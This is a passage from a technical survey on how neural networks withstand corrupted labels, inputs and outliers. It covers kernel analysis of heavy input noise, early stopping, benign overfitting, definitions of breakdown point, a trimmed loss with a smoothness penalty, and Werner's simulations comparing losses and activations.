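To explain these results, Tahmassebpur and colleagues analyse networks with infinitely wide layers. In this limit, each weight moves so little during training that the parameter gradient at every input keeps its starting value, and the network behaves like a linear regression on those gradients. Its predictions then depend on the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. With the squared loss, the trained network's output for class i at a test image x* is

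fᵢ(x*) = Θ(x*, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · yᵢ.

Here X stands for the N training images, and yᵢ is a list with a 1 for each image of class i and a 0 for every other image.

The kernel depends on the images only through their overlaps. The overlap of two images is the average, over all d pixels, of the product of their pixel values. Tahmassebpur and colleagues scale each image so that its pixels have mean 0 and mean square 1, which makes its overlap with itself 1. They give the noise the same mean and variance.

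Corruption multiplies the expected overlap between a clean test image and a training image by 1 − p, and the expected overlap between two different training images by (1 − p)². At p = 0.97 these factors are 0.03 and 0.0009, so the training images keep a little expected overlap with the test image but almost none with one another. Every overlap also has a random error of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 784 pixels.

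The matrix Θ(X, X) therefore has values of nearly r + s on the diagonal and nearly s everywhere else. Multiplying a list that sums to zero by the inverse of such a matrix divides the list by r. With C classes of equal size, yᵢ is a constant list, with 1/C for every image, plus a remainder that sums to zero. The constant list adds the same amount to every class's output, so only the remainder affects the decision.

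The test image's kernel values in Θ(x*, X) equal a constant plus t(1 − p) times its clean overlap with each training image, where t is a number that depends on the network. Multiplying them by the remainder and dividing by r adds up the overlaps with class i and subtracts 1/C of the overlaps with all the images. With the random errors included, the result is

fᵢ(x*) ≈ constant + A·√(N/(Cd))·ξᵢ + B·(1 − p)·(N/C)·(overlap of x* with x̄ᵢ − x̄).

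Here x̄ᵢ is the average of the clean training images of class i, and x̄ is the average of all of them. The number ξᵢ is random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The term with A is the noise that corruption leaves behind, and the term with B is the signal. The network learns only from corrupt images, but its signal depends on the averages of the clean ones.

For example, suppose p = 0.97, each class has 400 training images, and a test image has an average clean overlap of 0.5 with its own class and 0.3 with another. Corruption reduces these overlaps to 0.015 and 0.009. The difference of 0.006 is too small to detect reliably from a single overlap, which has a random error of 0.036. Averaging over 400 images reduces the error to 0.0018 for each class and 0.0025 for the difference between two classes, so the right class leads by about 2.4 standard deviations. The network combines weak evidence from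 many pixels and images, as it combines votes under label noise.

The squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to (1 − p)²·d·N/C. If half as much of each image survives corruption, the same accuracy therefore requires four times as many images. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the dependence on N and d at p = 0.97, using 1,000 to 4,000 training images with sides of 28 to 64 pixels. The logarithm of the ratio rose with the logarithm of Nd at a slope of 1.03, compared with a predicted slope of 1.

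Depth and activation affect only the constants because, at p = 1, every training image has the same distribution. The activation-dependent averages in each layer's kernel formula are therefore the same for every training image, so each layer multiplies all the surviving overlaps by a single factor. Changing the activation changes A and B without giving any class an advantage.

The sign of B also matters, because a network with a negative B would assign a test image to the class whose average it resembles least. Tahmassebpur and colleagues prove that B is not negative when the images and the noise are scaled as above, but there is no such guarantee with other scalings.

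### Limits of the class-average rule

Tahmassebpur and colleagues compared the formula with real networks of width 2,048, trained on 4,000 images with the squared loss. They estimated its three coefficients from the networks' outputs at p = 0.97. The formula matched the networks' average outputs almost exactly, and their accuracy from about p = 0.9 upwards. Below that, the networks were more accurate than the formula predicts, so the results at 75% and 80% corruption fall outside the range that the theory explains.

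The rule also requires the class averages to differ. Suppose one class contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A network can easily separate them when the data are clean, but both averages are (0, 0), so the signal term is zero. Tahmassebpur and colleagues therefore do not claim that networks tolerate heavy input noise on every data set.

The derivation allows any noise distribution with a finite variance, but the size of the variance matters. In a network without hidden layers, the kernel is a constant plus a multiple of the overlap, and near p = 1, noise of variance v reduces the squared signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of v. If the random pixel values had a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, the network would need about 10,000 times as many images.

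They also compared two bounded activation functions, tanh and the similar S-shaped function erf, with GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU that grow without limit. For each activation, they trained networks on 50 noisy versions of 4,000 MNIST images, with additive noise and p between 0.9 and 1. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, though tanh and Swish did modestly better at the highest noise levels. Because tanh is bounded and Swish is not, boundedness does not explain their advantage.

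This agrees with the theory, in which the activation's effect on the noise-to-signal ratio shrinks rapidly as N grows. ReLU was not among the four activations compared, but five-layer ReLU networks also broadly followed the class-average formula. The comparisons included no extreme inputs, so they cannot show whether bounded activations help against them.

### Stopping before the network fits the wrong labels

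When each image has only one label, a large network can eventually memorise the wrong labels, but it may reach a good solution first. *Memorization in image classification* credits Arpit and colleagues (2017) with observing that networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST images, some with random labels. After 200 epochs the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and classified test images poorly. When they stopped training after a few epochs, test accuracy stayed high. Even when half the images had random labels, about nine in ten of them wrong, the early-stopped network assigned the true class to nearly all the training images.

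A linear model with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how gradient descent can learn correct labels before it fits a wrong one. Four examples have inputs (1, −0.05) and the correct label 1. A fifth has inputs (1, 0.2) and the wrong label −1. The weights 0.6 and −8 fit all five labels exactly. Under the squared loss, each weight approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the sum of its squared inputs over the five examples. This sum is 5 for the first weight and 0.05 for the second, so the first converges 100 times faster. When the first weight is within 1% of 0.6, the second has only reached about −0.4, and the five predictions lie between 0.5 and 0.62. All of them, including the prediction for the mislabelled example, are closer to 1 than to −1.

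Li and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, in which the parameter gradients take the place of the inputs. They assume the training inputs have length 1 and lie in tight, well-separated clusters, each with a single true class. The activation must have bounded first and second derivatives, so the logistic function, tanh and softplus qualify, but ReLU does not because of its kink. The width the hidden layer needs depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the hidden layer.

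They allow only modest corruption. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1 that differ by at least δ, and at most δ/8 of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. This limit is 25% for two classes labelled −1 and 1, and 2.8% for ten equally spaced labels. The squared loss explains most of this restriction. It draws the prediction towards the average label in the cluster, and a wrong share ρ can move that average by up to 2ρ. The nearest label is certain to be correct only if 2ρ is below δ/2, so ρ must be below δ/4.

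A second theorem shows that a network's weights must move far from their starting values to fit wrong labels. If two inputs are a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the weights must move by at least an amount roughly proportional to δ/ε. In the linear example, halving the distances between the inputs would double the second weight to −16. Stopping training early keeps the weights from moving that far, but Werner's definition of breakdown follows training indefinitely, so it doesn't account for this protection.

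### Fitting every wrong label without much harm

Training to the end can also be harmless, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer when the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples.

In their setting, the inputs of one class scatter around a point μ and those of the other around −μ. A small share η of the labels is wrong, and an adversary may choose which inputs are more likely to have wrong labels. Gradient descent trains the hidden layer with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The network ends up fitting every training label, and its error rate on new examples from the same noisy source is at most

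η + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of input dimensions and C is a constant. The η is there because a share of the test labels is wrong too. When n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than d, the network almost always predicts the true class.

Wrong labels do little harm here because, in so many dimensions, the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, so the network can fit one example with very little effect on its predictions for the others. Each example also has a small effect along μ, in the right direction if its label is correct and the wrong direction otherwise. Frei and colleagues prove that, throughout training, the loss derivative at one example is never more than a fixed multiple of the derivative at another. The wrong labels therefore cannot outweigh the correct ones if there are few enough of them. The multiple in their proof is larger than 16,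 so a wrong label could count as much as 16 correct ones, and the argument covers only error rates below about 6%.

The theorem requires an activation whose slope stays between some positive number and 1. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, meets this condition. ReLU, the logistic function and tanh do not, because their slopes reach or approach zero. The proof therefore does not cover saturating activations, which reduce the leverage of extreme inputs.

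The number of input dimensions must also exceed a multiple of the square of the number of training examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each would need billions of pixels instead of 784. Frei and colleagues leave open whether benign overfitting occurs in networks when there are more examples than input dimensions, as in MNIST.

Work on deeper networks suggests that memorised labels may affect some layers more than others. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes networks trained on completely random labels with data augmentation, which shows the network altered versions of each image. Only the last layers fitted the random labels, and the earlier ones still learned useful features. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers the related hypothesis that, in networks trained on shuffled labels, some layers may retain much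 more ability to predict the true labels than the network's output shows. A separate probe trained on those layers' outputs could then recover it.

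## Should the weights stay bounded, or only the fitted function?

In benign overfitting, a network reproduces every bad example and still predicts well elsewhere. Whether such a network has broken down depends on which quantity has to stay finite. Werner's definition requires the weights to stay finite, and it counts some harmless fits as failures. The fitted function is a better criterion for prediction, but a flexible function can be very wrong at one input and right at all the others, so the definition must also specify the inputs at which the function has to stay bounded.

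### Different weights, same function

A ReLU node f(x) = v·max(0, wx) computes the same function if w is multiplied by any positive number c and v is divided by c. For example, it computes max(0, x) whether w and v are both 1 or w is a million and v is a millionth. If c grew without limit, the weights would break down, but no prediction would change. Weights can also be arbitrarily large in networks with bounded activations without affecting the function, because two tanh nodes with the same input weights and with output weights A and −A cancel exactly.

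Training rarely moves the weights in this direction by itself. The loss depends on the node's two weights, v and w, only through their product, so v ∂L/∂v = w ∂L/∂w. Very small gradient steps therefore change v² and w² by equal amounts. If both weights start at 1, w can diverge only if the product vw does too.

If the weights stay within fixed limits, so does the prediction at any given input, but the predictions do not necessarily diverge when the weights do.

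Stromberg and Ruppert (1989), in *Breakdown in Nonlinear Regression*, show that the breakdown point depends on the choice of parameter. When a model is described by an angle between −90° and 90°, least squares has a breakdown point of 1, because an angle cannot go to infinity. Converting the angle to a parameter that can take any real value, as the slope of a line can, lowers the breakdown point to 1/n, even though the model and the method are the same.

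### Bounded ranges

Limiting the size of an estimate can rule out breakdown by definition. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, illustrate this with a line through the origin, whose slope they estimate by least squares and cut off at n and −n, where n is the number of examples. With 100 examples, one enormous outlier can move the slope from 0 to 100 but no further, so the breakdown point is 1. The estimate is also consistent, because the limits widen as n grows and eventually have no effect on clean data.

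Adding 1,000x to every response exposes the weakness. The least-squares slope rises by 1,000, but the cut-off estimate cannot exceed 100. Davies and Gather argue that comparing breakdown points is useful only among equivariant estimates, meaning those that shift with the data. Early stopping also fails this requirement, because the earlier single-bias network, stopped after 1,000 steps, could not reach clean responses of 500.

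Werner cites the same paper when he discusses responses rescaled to between 0 and 1. Many of his networks failed to converge on these responses when the outliers were large and numerous, although no formal breakdown was possible. Converting the predictions back to the original units also brings the damage back. For the responses 1 to 9 and a million, least squares on the rescaled data gives b = 0.1, which looks harmless but corresponds to 100,004.5 in the original units. Even a robust loss leaves little margin for error here, because 0.001 on the rescaled axis is about 1,000 in the original units.

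Some quantities, such as compass directions, cannot be infinite. For these, Davies and Gather, in *Addendum to the Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"*, say that an estimate breaks down when it is no longer defined. For example, if half the readings point north and half point south, there is no average direction. Their upper bound on the breakdown point for directional data is 1/2.

### Breakdown judged by fitted values

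Stromberg and Ruppert compare how far contamination moves a fitted value with how far the model could move it at all. Let f(x; θ̂(Z)) be the fitted value at input x after training on the clean data Z. Breakdown occurs at x at the smallest fraction m/n for which

sup over Z′ of abs(f(x; θ̂(Z′)) − f(x; θ̂(Z))) = sup over θ of abs(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ̂(Z))),

where Z′ ranges over all data sets with m examples replaced. The breakdown point is the lowest such fraction over all inputs at which the model can give more than one value. Changing the parameters from angles to slopes, or rescaling the weights of a ReLU node, has no effect on it. For a straight line it equals the classical breakdown point.

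With least squares, the breakdown point of the fitted function is 1/n for nearly every regression model, provided that a best fit exists for every data set. This can be proved by moving one example to the input where the prediction is evaluated and letting its response go to infinity. A single outlier can therefore ruin the predictions as well as the weights of a network trained to the minimum of the squared loss, whatever its activation function.

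Least median of squares and least trimmed squares do much better on simple curves. For the Michaelis–Menten curve Vx/(K + x), which describes the speed of an enzyme reaction at concentration x, they break down only when more than half of the examples are bad. Breakdown takes one more bad example than it does for a straight line, because the curve always passes through the origin, which acts as an extra good point.

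The theorem behind this result requires that if the fitted value at one input goes to infinity, the fitted values at nearly all the training inputs do too. A straight line meets this condition because it can then stay bounded at no more than one training input, but a flexible network fails it because its value at one input can grow without limit while its values at all the others stay the same.

A fit can also break down when the model's outputs are bounded. Stromberg and Ruppert fitted the logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1, to 13 points at the inputs −4 to 8. Corrupting four points is enough to break the least-median fit, even if every response stays between 0 and 1. Two of the points move to just left of −0.5 with response 0, and the other two move to just right of it with response 1. A sudden step at −0.5 then fits seven of the 13 points to within 0.0001, and the least-median method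 chooses it because only seven points need to fit well. At input 0, where the response was 0.33, the fitted value goes to 1, which is as far as the curve can move.

Least squares breaks down if a single response goes to infinity, but if all the responses stay between 0 and 1, breaking it requires corrupting 12 of the 13 points. Davies and Gather get the same breakdown point, 1 − 1/n for n points, by clipping the responses to that interval before fitting. Bounding the responses reverses the ranking of the two methods.

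The least-squares fit can be poor despite their figure. Suppose the responses at −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 are each replaced by one minus their true value. The least-squares curve then runs only from about 0.4 to 0.6 over the 13 inputs, although the clean data run from 0 to 1. The fit is useless, even though only six of the points are bad and no breakdown has occurred. In a bounded range, the size of the error at a given share of bad data is more informative than the breakdown point.

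### Trimming plus a penalty on variation

For networks, Okuno and Yagishita use a definition of functional breakdown based on how much the fitted function varies, and they propose a training method designed to keep that variation finite.

Their method starts from the trimmed loss, which by itself does not protect a large network from outliers. Their networks have three hidden layers of 100 nodes, about 20,600 parameters, and train on 100 examples, of which the loss keeps h = 90. A network that can fit any 90 of the examples exactly can reduce the trimmed loss to zero whichever ten are left out, so minimizing the loss does not favor leaving out the outliers over ten good examples.

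The penalty supplies that reason. For a function f on a region Ω, the higher-order variation is

C(f) = Σᵢ wᵢ ∫ over Ω of abs(∂ᵢᵏf(x))^q dx,

where ∂ᵢᵏf is a k-th derivative of f, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and k and q are choices of the user. With one input and k = q = 1, it is the total distance that the curve travels up and down, so a bump of height 5 contributes 10. The training objective is

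(1/(2n)) × (sum of the h smallest squared residuals) + λC(f).

The fitted function needs a steep peak to pass through an outlier, and that peak adds to C. Leaving out outliers therefore reduces C more than leaving out good examples that lie close to a smooth surface. An ordinary penalty on the weights has this effect in spline or kernel regression, where the output is linear in the parameters. In a network, however, the size of the weights is only loosely related to the variation of the function.

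Functional breakdown occurs at the smallest fraction m/n for which replacing m examples can make C infinite. Okuno and Yagishita prove that this fraction is at least (n − h + 1)/n, so with n = 100 and h = 90 the method tolerates ten bad examples. The proof compares the trained network with a fixed function, such as the zero function. If at most n − h examples are bad, at least h good ones remain, so the objective of the zero function is at most M₀ = Σyᵢ²/(2n), summed over the clean responses. The trained network minimises the objective, so its objective is also at most M₀, and so is λC.

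If the clean responses have a mean square of 0.3 and λ = 0.001, then M₀ is 0.15 and C is at most 150, whether the ten outliers are at 5 or at five billion. The argument places no condition on the corrupted inputs or the shape of the activation function. Unlike Ghosh and Jana's theorems, it covers both input and response outliers.

### How much the variation bound controls

The predictions can grow without bound even when the variation is finite. Suppose k = 1, h = 50, and 50 of the 100 responses equal a very large number M. The constant function M fits those 50 exactly and has no slope, so its objective is zero, the lowest possible value. The theorem applies and C is finite, but every prediction is off by about M. With h = 20, the theorem gives a breakdown point of at least 81%, which no equivariant estimate could achieve for its fitted values.

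The same proof gives a stronger guarantee if h is well above half of n. With h = 90 and ten outliers, at least 80 of the 90 examples that the loss keeps are good. Their squared residuals add up to at most 2nM₀ = 30, so the network's prediction at each of these inputs is within 5.5 of the true response. Away from them, the guarantee depends on how many inputs the network has. A peak of height H and width s in J dimensions has k-th derivatives of about H/sᵏ over a volume of about sᴶ, so it adds roughly

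H^q · s^(J − kq)

to the variation. With two inputs and k = q = 2, this is H²/s², and narrower peaks cost more. With five inputs it is H²s, so the network can make a tall peak as cheap as it likes by narrowing it.

The penalty also depends on the activation function, although the proof does not depend on it. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks. Randomly chosen evaluation points almost never land on a kink, so the computed k = 2 penalty is practically always zero. A penalty on first derivatives still works with ReLU. Okuno and Yagishita assume a sufficiently smooth network and used the logistic function in their experiments.

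### The training algorithm

Minimising the objective directly is awkward, because the network's parameters determine the order of the residuals and the penalty contains an integral. Okuno and Yagishita avoid the sorting problem by giving each example i an extra adjustable number ξᵢ and minimising

(1/n)·Σ(rᵢ − ξᵢ)² + (1/n) × (sum of the h smallest ξᵢ²).

For a kept example, the loss is smallest at ξ = r/2, where it equals r²/4 + r²/4 = r²/2. For a dropped example, ξ = r makes the loss zero. The minimum over the ξᵢ is therefore half the trimmed loss. The network's gradient depends on rᵢ − ξᵢ, so an outlier stops contributing to the gradient once its ξ equals its residual.

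The algorithm avoids computing the integral by drawing new random points from Ω at each step and averaging the derivatives there. The printed formula omits the volume of Ω, which amounts to using a smaller λ. When there are ties among the ξᵢ, the trimmed term has no unique slope, so the algorithm uses a supergradient, meaning any one of the slopes valid at that point.

With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, the algorithm's smallest expected squared distance from stationarity over T steps provably falls at least as fast as (log T)/√T, up to a constant, provided the gradient of the smooth part of the objective does not change too abruptly. The proof guarantees a nearly stationary point, whereas the breakdown theorem concerns the global minimum. The proof also does not cover Adam, the variant of gradient descent used in the experiments, which adapts the step for each weight.

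### Experiments with the penalised trimmed loss

Okuno and Yagishita tested the method on four surfaces over a 10 × 10 grid of inputs between 0 and 2π. The checkered surface is sin(2x₁)cos(2x₂), the volcano is a ring-shaped ridge, the stripe is sin(2(x₁ + x₂)), and the plane is x₁ − x₂. They added normal noise with standard deviation 0.2 and replaced 3% of the responses with values close to 5. The table gives the average squared prediction error at 10,000 new points over five runs.

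| Method | Checkered | Volcano | Stripe | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Huber's loss | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| Network, Huber's loss | 0.634 | 1.031 | 0.488 | 0.043 |
| Network, Tukey's loss | 0.458 | 0.413 | 0.304 | 0.017 |
| Network that repeatedly excludes high-loss examples | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.527 | 0.011 |
| Network, trimmed loss and penalty, k = 1 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.223 | 0.010 |
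| Network, trimmed loss and penalty, k = 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

On the checkered surface, the network with Huber's loss did about five times worse than a linear fit, which cannot follow the pattern. The Tukey network's error on that surface had a standard deviation of 0.655 across runs, larger than its average error, compared with 0.016 for the penalised method with k = 2.

The comparison may understate how well Tukey's loss can perform. Okuno and Yagishita set its threshold to 4.685 and do not mention dividing the residuals by the noise scale. If they applied the threshold directly, an outlier at 5 falls inside it wherever the fitted surface is above about 0.3, and pulls the surface upwards. Dividing by the noise scale would have lowered the effective threshold to 0.94, which excludes every outlier on the checkered, volcano and stripe surfaces as long as the fit stays near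 the true surface.

A further test on the checkered surface evaluated the two parts of the method separately and together. The error was 0.187 with the trimmed loss alone, 0.356 with the penalty alone and 0.064 with both. With trimming alone, the network followed the true surface over most of the region but had sharp peaks near the outliers. With the penalty alone, the outliers distorted the fitted surface far beyond their neighbourhood.

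They also used three public data sets with 345 to 414 examples each, and raised 5% of the training responses by two standard deviations. On car fuel consumption, the versions of their method had errors of 0.21 to 0.23, compared with 0.75 to 1.13 for the other networks. On property prices, the errors were 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 1.09 to 2.15. On liver disorders, the network that repeatedly excludes high-loss examples did best, with 1.15 against 1.55 to 1.63. They report no results on the uncorrupted data, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from resisting outliers. A smoothness penalty also reduces ordinary overfitting, which is a serious risk with about 20,000 parameters and fewer than 300 training examples.

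Choosing λ is harder when the validation data also contain outliers. Okuno and Yagishita held out 20% of the corrupted data and scored each setting by its trimmed loss on that held-out data. The average scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the average errors on clean test data, so the trimmed score is a usable guide.

### Where the function has to stay bounded

The sharp peaks left by trimming alone raise the question of how to count a large error in a small place. Suppose 100 examples have inputs 1 to 100, the true function is zero, and the response at input 50 is 1,000 instead of 0. Least squares with a single bias predicts 10 everywhere. A network with three ReLU nodes can instead compute

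100,000 × [max(0, x − 49.99) − 2·max(0, x − 50) + max(0, x − 50.01)],

which is a triangular peak that reaches 1,000 at input 50 and is zero outside the interval from 49.99 to 50.01.

| Error for inputs between 1 and 100 | Constant 10 | Narrow peak |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average absolute error | 10 | 0.10 |
| Average squared error | 100 | 67 |
| Error at the 99 clean training inputs | 10 | 0 |
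| Steepest slope | 0 | 100,000 |

The peaked function's largest error is 100 times the constant's, but its average absolute error is 100 times smaller. Their average squared errors are closer because squaring gives the peak more weight. If the outlier grows to a million, the constant rises to 10,000, while the peaked function still has zero error at the clean inputs. The peaked function's average absolute error also grows, to about 100, unless the peak gets narrower as it gets taller.

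Stromberg and Ruppert's breakdown point measures the worst case over inputs, as does the requirement in Ghosh and Jana's theorem that the fitted values stay finite at all the training inputs. By such measures, a network that fits every example has a breakdown point of 1/n, because an attacker could put the outlier at any given input. But a single outlier cannot be at every input at once. An average over clean inputs measures the damage from one particular corrupted data set, and that damage can be tiny.

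For prediction, the average error on clean inputs is usually the right criterion, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the good training inputs. The largest error matters more if one bad prediction could do serious harm. For example, a network that sets drug doses could have a low average error and still get the dose badly wrong for a patient whose measurements fall where the error peaks.

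Parameters have to stay bounded when they have a meaning of their own. In the Michaelis–Menten curve, y = Vx/(K + x), V is the highest speed the reaction can reach. If V and K are both a million, the curve is practically the straight line y = x at concentrations up to 10, so its fitted values there are moderate. A chemist can accept this fit for predictions in that range, but not for estimating V.

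Individual weights in a network have no such meaning. People who interpret a network usually look at its slope, or how strongly the output responds to each input. Near input 50, the peak's slope of 100,000 would badly mislead them, even though the network's slope is zero over more than 99.9% of the range.

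## Do trained networks behave as the theorems predict?

In regression experiments with planted outliers, trained networks mostly fail in the cases the theorems predict. Networks trained with the squared loss fit corrupted responses whatever their activation function. Extreme inputs ruin softplus networks but barely affect logistic ones, and redescending losses usually do better than Huber's. However, a loss with a claimed breakdown point of 50% can still give a poor fit when only 20% of the responses are wrong. The networks in these experiments are small by modern standards, and only Werner varied the activation function while keeping the task the same.

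### Early experiments

Robust losses for networks date from the 1990s. Ghosh and Jana explain that Liano's 1996 loss assumes heavy-tailed Cauchy noise. The loss for a residual r is ln(1 + r²/2). Its derivative reaches a maximum of 0.71 and then falls roughly like 2/r, so it is still 0.02 at a residual of 100. In 2007 Rusiecki trained networks on a trimmed squared loss, and Kalina and Vidnerová later adapted other robust regression methods to networks. According to Werner, Rusiecki had already observed that input outliers do limited damage to networks with S-shaped activations, although trimming still improved the fit.

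Beliakov, Kelarev and Yearwood (2011), in *Robust artificial neural networks and outlier detection*, refined the trimming because a criterion that always drops half of the data can drop good examples. On the function abs(x)^(2/3), which has a sharp point at zero, that criterion treated the examples near the point as outliers, and the fitted curve missed it. Their own criterion drops only examples whose residuals exceed a multiple of the median absolute residual, and it adds a fixed penalty for each example dropped. After this first fit, they retrain the network on the remaining examples by ordinary least squares.

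The experiment changed up to half of the training responses to about 10,000, while the true function abs(x)^(2/3) stayed below 1.6. With one input, 5,000 examples and a noise level of 0.1, both the proposed method and ordinary training had a root mean squared error of 0.008 when there were no outliers. With 50% outliers, the errors were 0.009 for the proposed method and 3,736 for ordinary training. With 20% outliers, the proposed method's error was 0.419, perhaps because the search ended in a poor local minimum. The first fit took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as ordinary training, even on a graphics processor and with at most about 100 weights. All the outliers had ordinary inputs, so the experiment did not test robustness to outliers in the inputs.

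### Werner's simulation

Werner tested response outliers, input outliers and cell-wise errors separately. He drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution, combined them into a weighted sum z with random coefficients, and set the response to z, sin(abs(z))/abs(z) or abs(z)^(−2/3), plus noise. He replaced 10%, 25% or 40% of the responses, input rows or single cells with values scattered around 10, 100 or 1,000. For each setting, he used 100 data sets and clean test data.

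| Inputs | Training examples | Parameters, two layers of ten nodes | Parameters, ten layers of five nodes | Rows left clean by 10% cell-wise errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 181 | 306 | 53% |
| 20 | 500 | 331 | 381 | 11% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 631 | 531 | 0.5% |

He trained each network with the logistic or the softplus activation function and with one of six losses: the squared loss, Huber's, Tukey's, and the squared loss with the largest 10%, 25% or 50% trimmed. He used both raw responses and responses rescaled to between 0 and 1. There were 15,552 configurations in total.

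Plain gradient steps made the gradients explode when the outliers were large, as his proposition about the first training step predicts. He therefore used resilient backpropagation, whose sign-based updates limit the damage one enormous gradient can do in a step. As a result, the simulation doesn't show how networks behave under plain gradient descent.

One of the three response functions, printed as abs(z)^(−2/3), makes the comparison harder to interpret because it goes to infinity as z approaches zero and has infinite variance. With five inputs and 150 examples, the largest clean response is typically around 14, which exceeds the mildest planted outliers. The minus sign may be a misprint, since Ghosh and Jana, as well as Beliakov and colleagues, use the exponent +2/3.

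### Logistic and softplus networks

With logistic nodes, input outliers raised the test error only slightly on the small data sets, and making the outliers larger had essentially no further effect. In some settings with 50 inputs, the error was lower than on clean data. With softplus nodes, input outliers led to large test errors, and fewer networks converged. Rescaling the responses did not help much, because it happens once, before training, and the network's predictions at the extreme inputs are still very large.

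Saturation explains the logistic result. If a logistic node's input weights add up to 0.5 and its bias is zero, it outputs 0.993 for an outlier with every input at 10, and almost exactly 1 when every input is 100 or 1,000. A softplus node with the same weights and bias outputs about 5, 50 and 500 for these outliers.

The design also favours the logistic network. The outliers shift all the inputs by the same amount. With five inputs and a shift of 1,000, a randomly initialised node's weighted sum has about a 0.1% chance of staying between −3 and 3. At the start of training, there are therefore almost no extreme inputs at right angles to a node's weights, the kind of outlier that keeps its leverage in a logistic network. The corrupted rows also keep their ordinary responses, so a network that fits them too closely still predicts values within the normal range, which limits the harm. The experiment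 supports the claim that logistic networks resist large input errors in a typical direction, but it doesn't test the worst case.

Werner did not test ReLU, but it would probably fail as softplus did, because the two functions have practically the same value and slope at an input of 1,000 on the rising side.

The logistic function gave no protection against response outliers. With 50 inputs and the true function sin(abs(z))/abs(z), the test error under the squared loss reached more than a million times that of the more robust losses. Least squares should produce errors of this size. The true function only ranges from about −0.2 to 1, so if 40% of the responses are near 1,000, the average response rises by about 400. A network that predicts this average has a squared error of about 160,000.

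### Trimming, Huber's loss and Tukey's loss

Contamination hurt performance most under the squared loss and the 10% trimmed loss. Trimming 50% did well in most settings, and when any softplus networks converged on heavily contaminated data, those trained with 50% trimming were usually among them. On clean data, however, 50% trimming sometimes discarded too much information and gave a worse fit.

Trimming 25% of the examples did not always protect against 25% contamination, partly because of rounding. With 150 examples, Werner's procedure rounds the number of corrupted responses up from 37.5 to 38 and the number of examples kept up from 112.5 to 113, so it drops only 37. At least one outlier therefore always remains in the average, and his proposition on trimming predicts breakdown in that case. With 500 or 1,000 examples, the procedure drops exactly as many examples as it corrupts.

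With cell-wise errors, the number of wrong responses varies between data sets. When 25% of the 900 cells in the smallest data set are wrong, an average of 37.5 of the 150 responses are wrong, so roughly half of the data sets have more wrong responses than 25% trimming can remove. Only about 18% of the rows are entirely clean, yet Werner reports that 50% trimming worked remarkably well in one such setting with logistic nodes. A plausible reason is that the trimming removes the wrong responses while the logistic nodes limit the effect of the wrong inputs, and that neither would be enough alone.

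Werner set the threshold δ of Huber's loss to the current median absolute residual, so the loss always caps half of the residuals. Huber's loss did very well on rescaled responses with logistic nodes, and clearly worse on raw responses with many outliers. In theory, it should degrade without breaking down. If 40% of the responses lie far above the rest, the median of all the responses falls at the 83rd percentile of the good ones, about one standard deviation too high. With 10% contamination, it falls at the 56th percentile, only 0.14 standard deviations too high.

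The small test errors on rescaled responses need care, because, as noted earlier, they can correspond to large errors in the original units.

Tukey's loss performed erratically, and Werner concludes that it is unsuitable for networks because its gradient vanishes for large residuals. His results depend heavily on the threshold, which he fixed at k = 4.685 without dividing the residuals by an estimate of the noise. The rescaled responses all lie between 0 and 1, so residuals seldom approach 4.685 and Tukey's loss is practically the same as the squared loss. For example, an outlier one unit from the fit still has 91% of the influence it has under the squared loss.

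On raw responses with softplus nodes, the threshold caused the opposite problem. After one or two steps, every residual exceeded it, so all the gradients were zero and training stopped. The software recorded these networks as converged. Tukey's loss with a threshold that adapts to the noise might have avoided both problems, but the simulation doesn't include it.

### Missing runs and deep networks

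Werner averages the test error only over runs that converged, meaning that all the partial derivatives fell below 0.01 within 100,000 steps, or 250,000 for the ten-layer networks. The averages also leave out errors too large for the software to represent. In one softplus setting with response outliers near 1,000, 76 of 100 networks trained with Tukey's loss converged on raw responses and only 9 on rescaled ones. The average over those nine runs excludes the other 91, which may have been much worse.

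Werner uses the share of failed runs as a proxy for the breakdown rate, but a network can converge and still predict poorly. Under the squared loss, logistic networks with ten layers converged more often than shallow ones. They sometimes converged more often on contaminated data than on clean data, although their test errors were large. He attributes this to overfitting, since the deep networks closely fit all the training responses, including the outliers.

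That explanation is plausible for 150 examples and 306 parameters, but less so for 1,000 examples and 531 parameters. The deep logistic networks may instead have been nearly constant. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so with five nodes per layer and standard normal starting weights, each extra layer shrinks the variation in the signal to roughly 56% or less of its previous size. After nine more layers, less than 1% of it remains. A network that starts this way can reach a point with small gradients by predicting the average response everywhere. Under the squared loss, that average includes the outliers. The training errors would distinguish the two explanations, since they are small if the network has fitted every response and large if it predicts a constant.

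Deep softplus networks were more fragile than shallow ones, even on clean data. Werner suggests that unbounded activations let the values grow from layer to layer. Training stopped after a fixed number of steps, so some of these networks may also have needed more training.

### Seven functions with milder outliers

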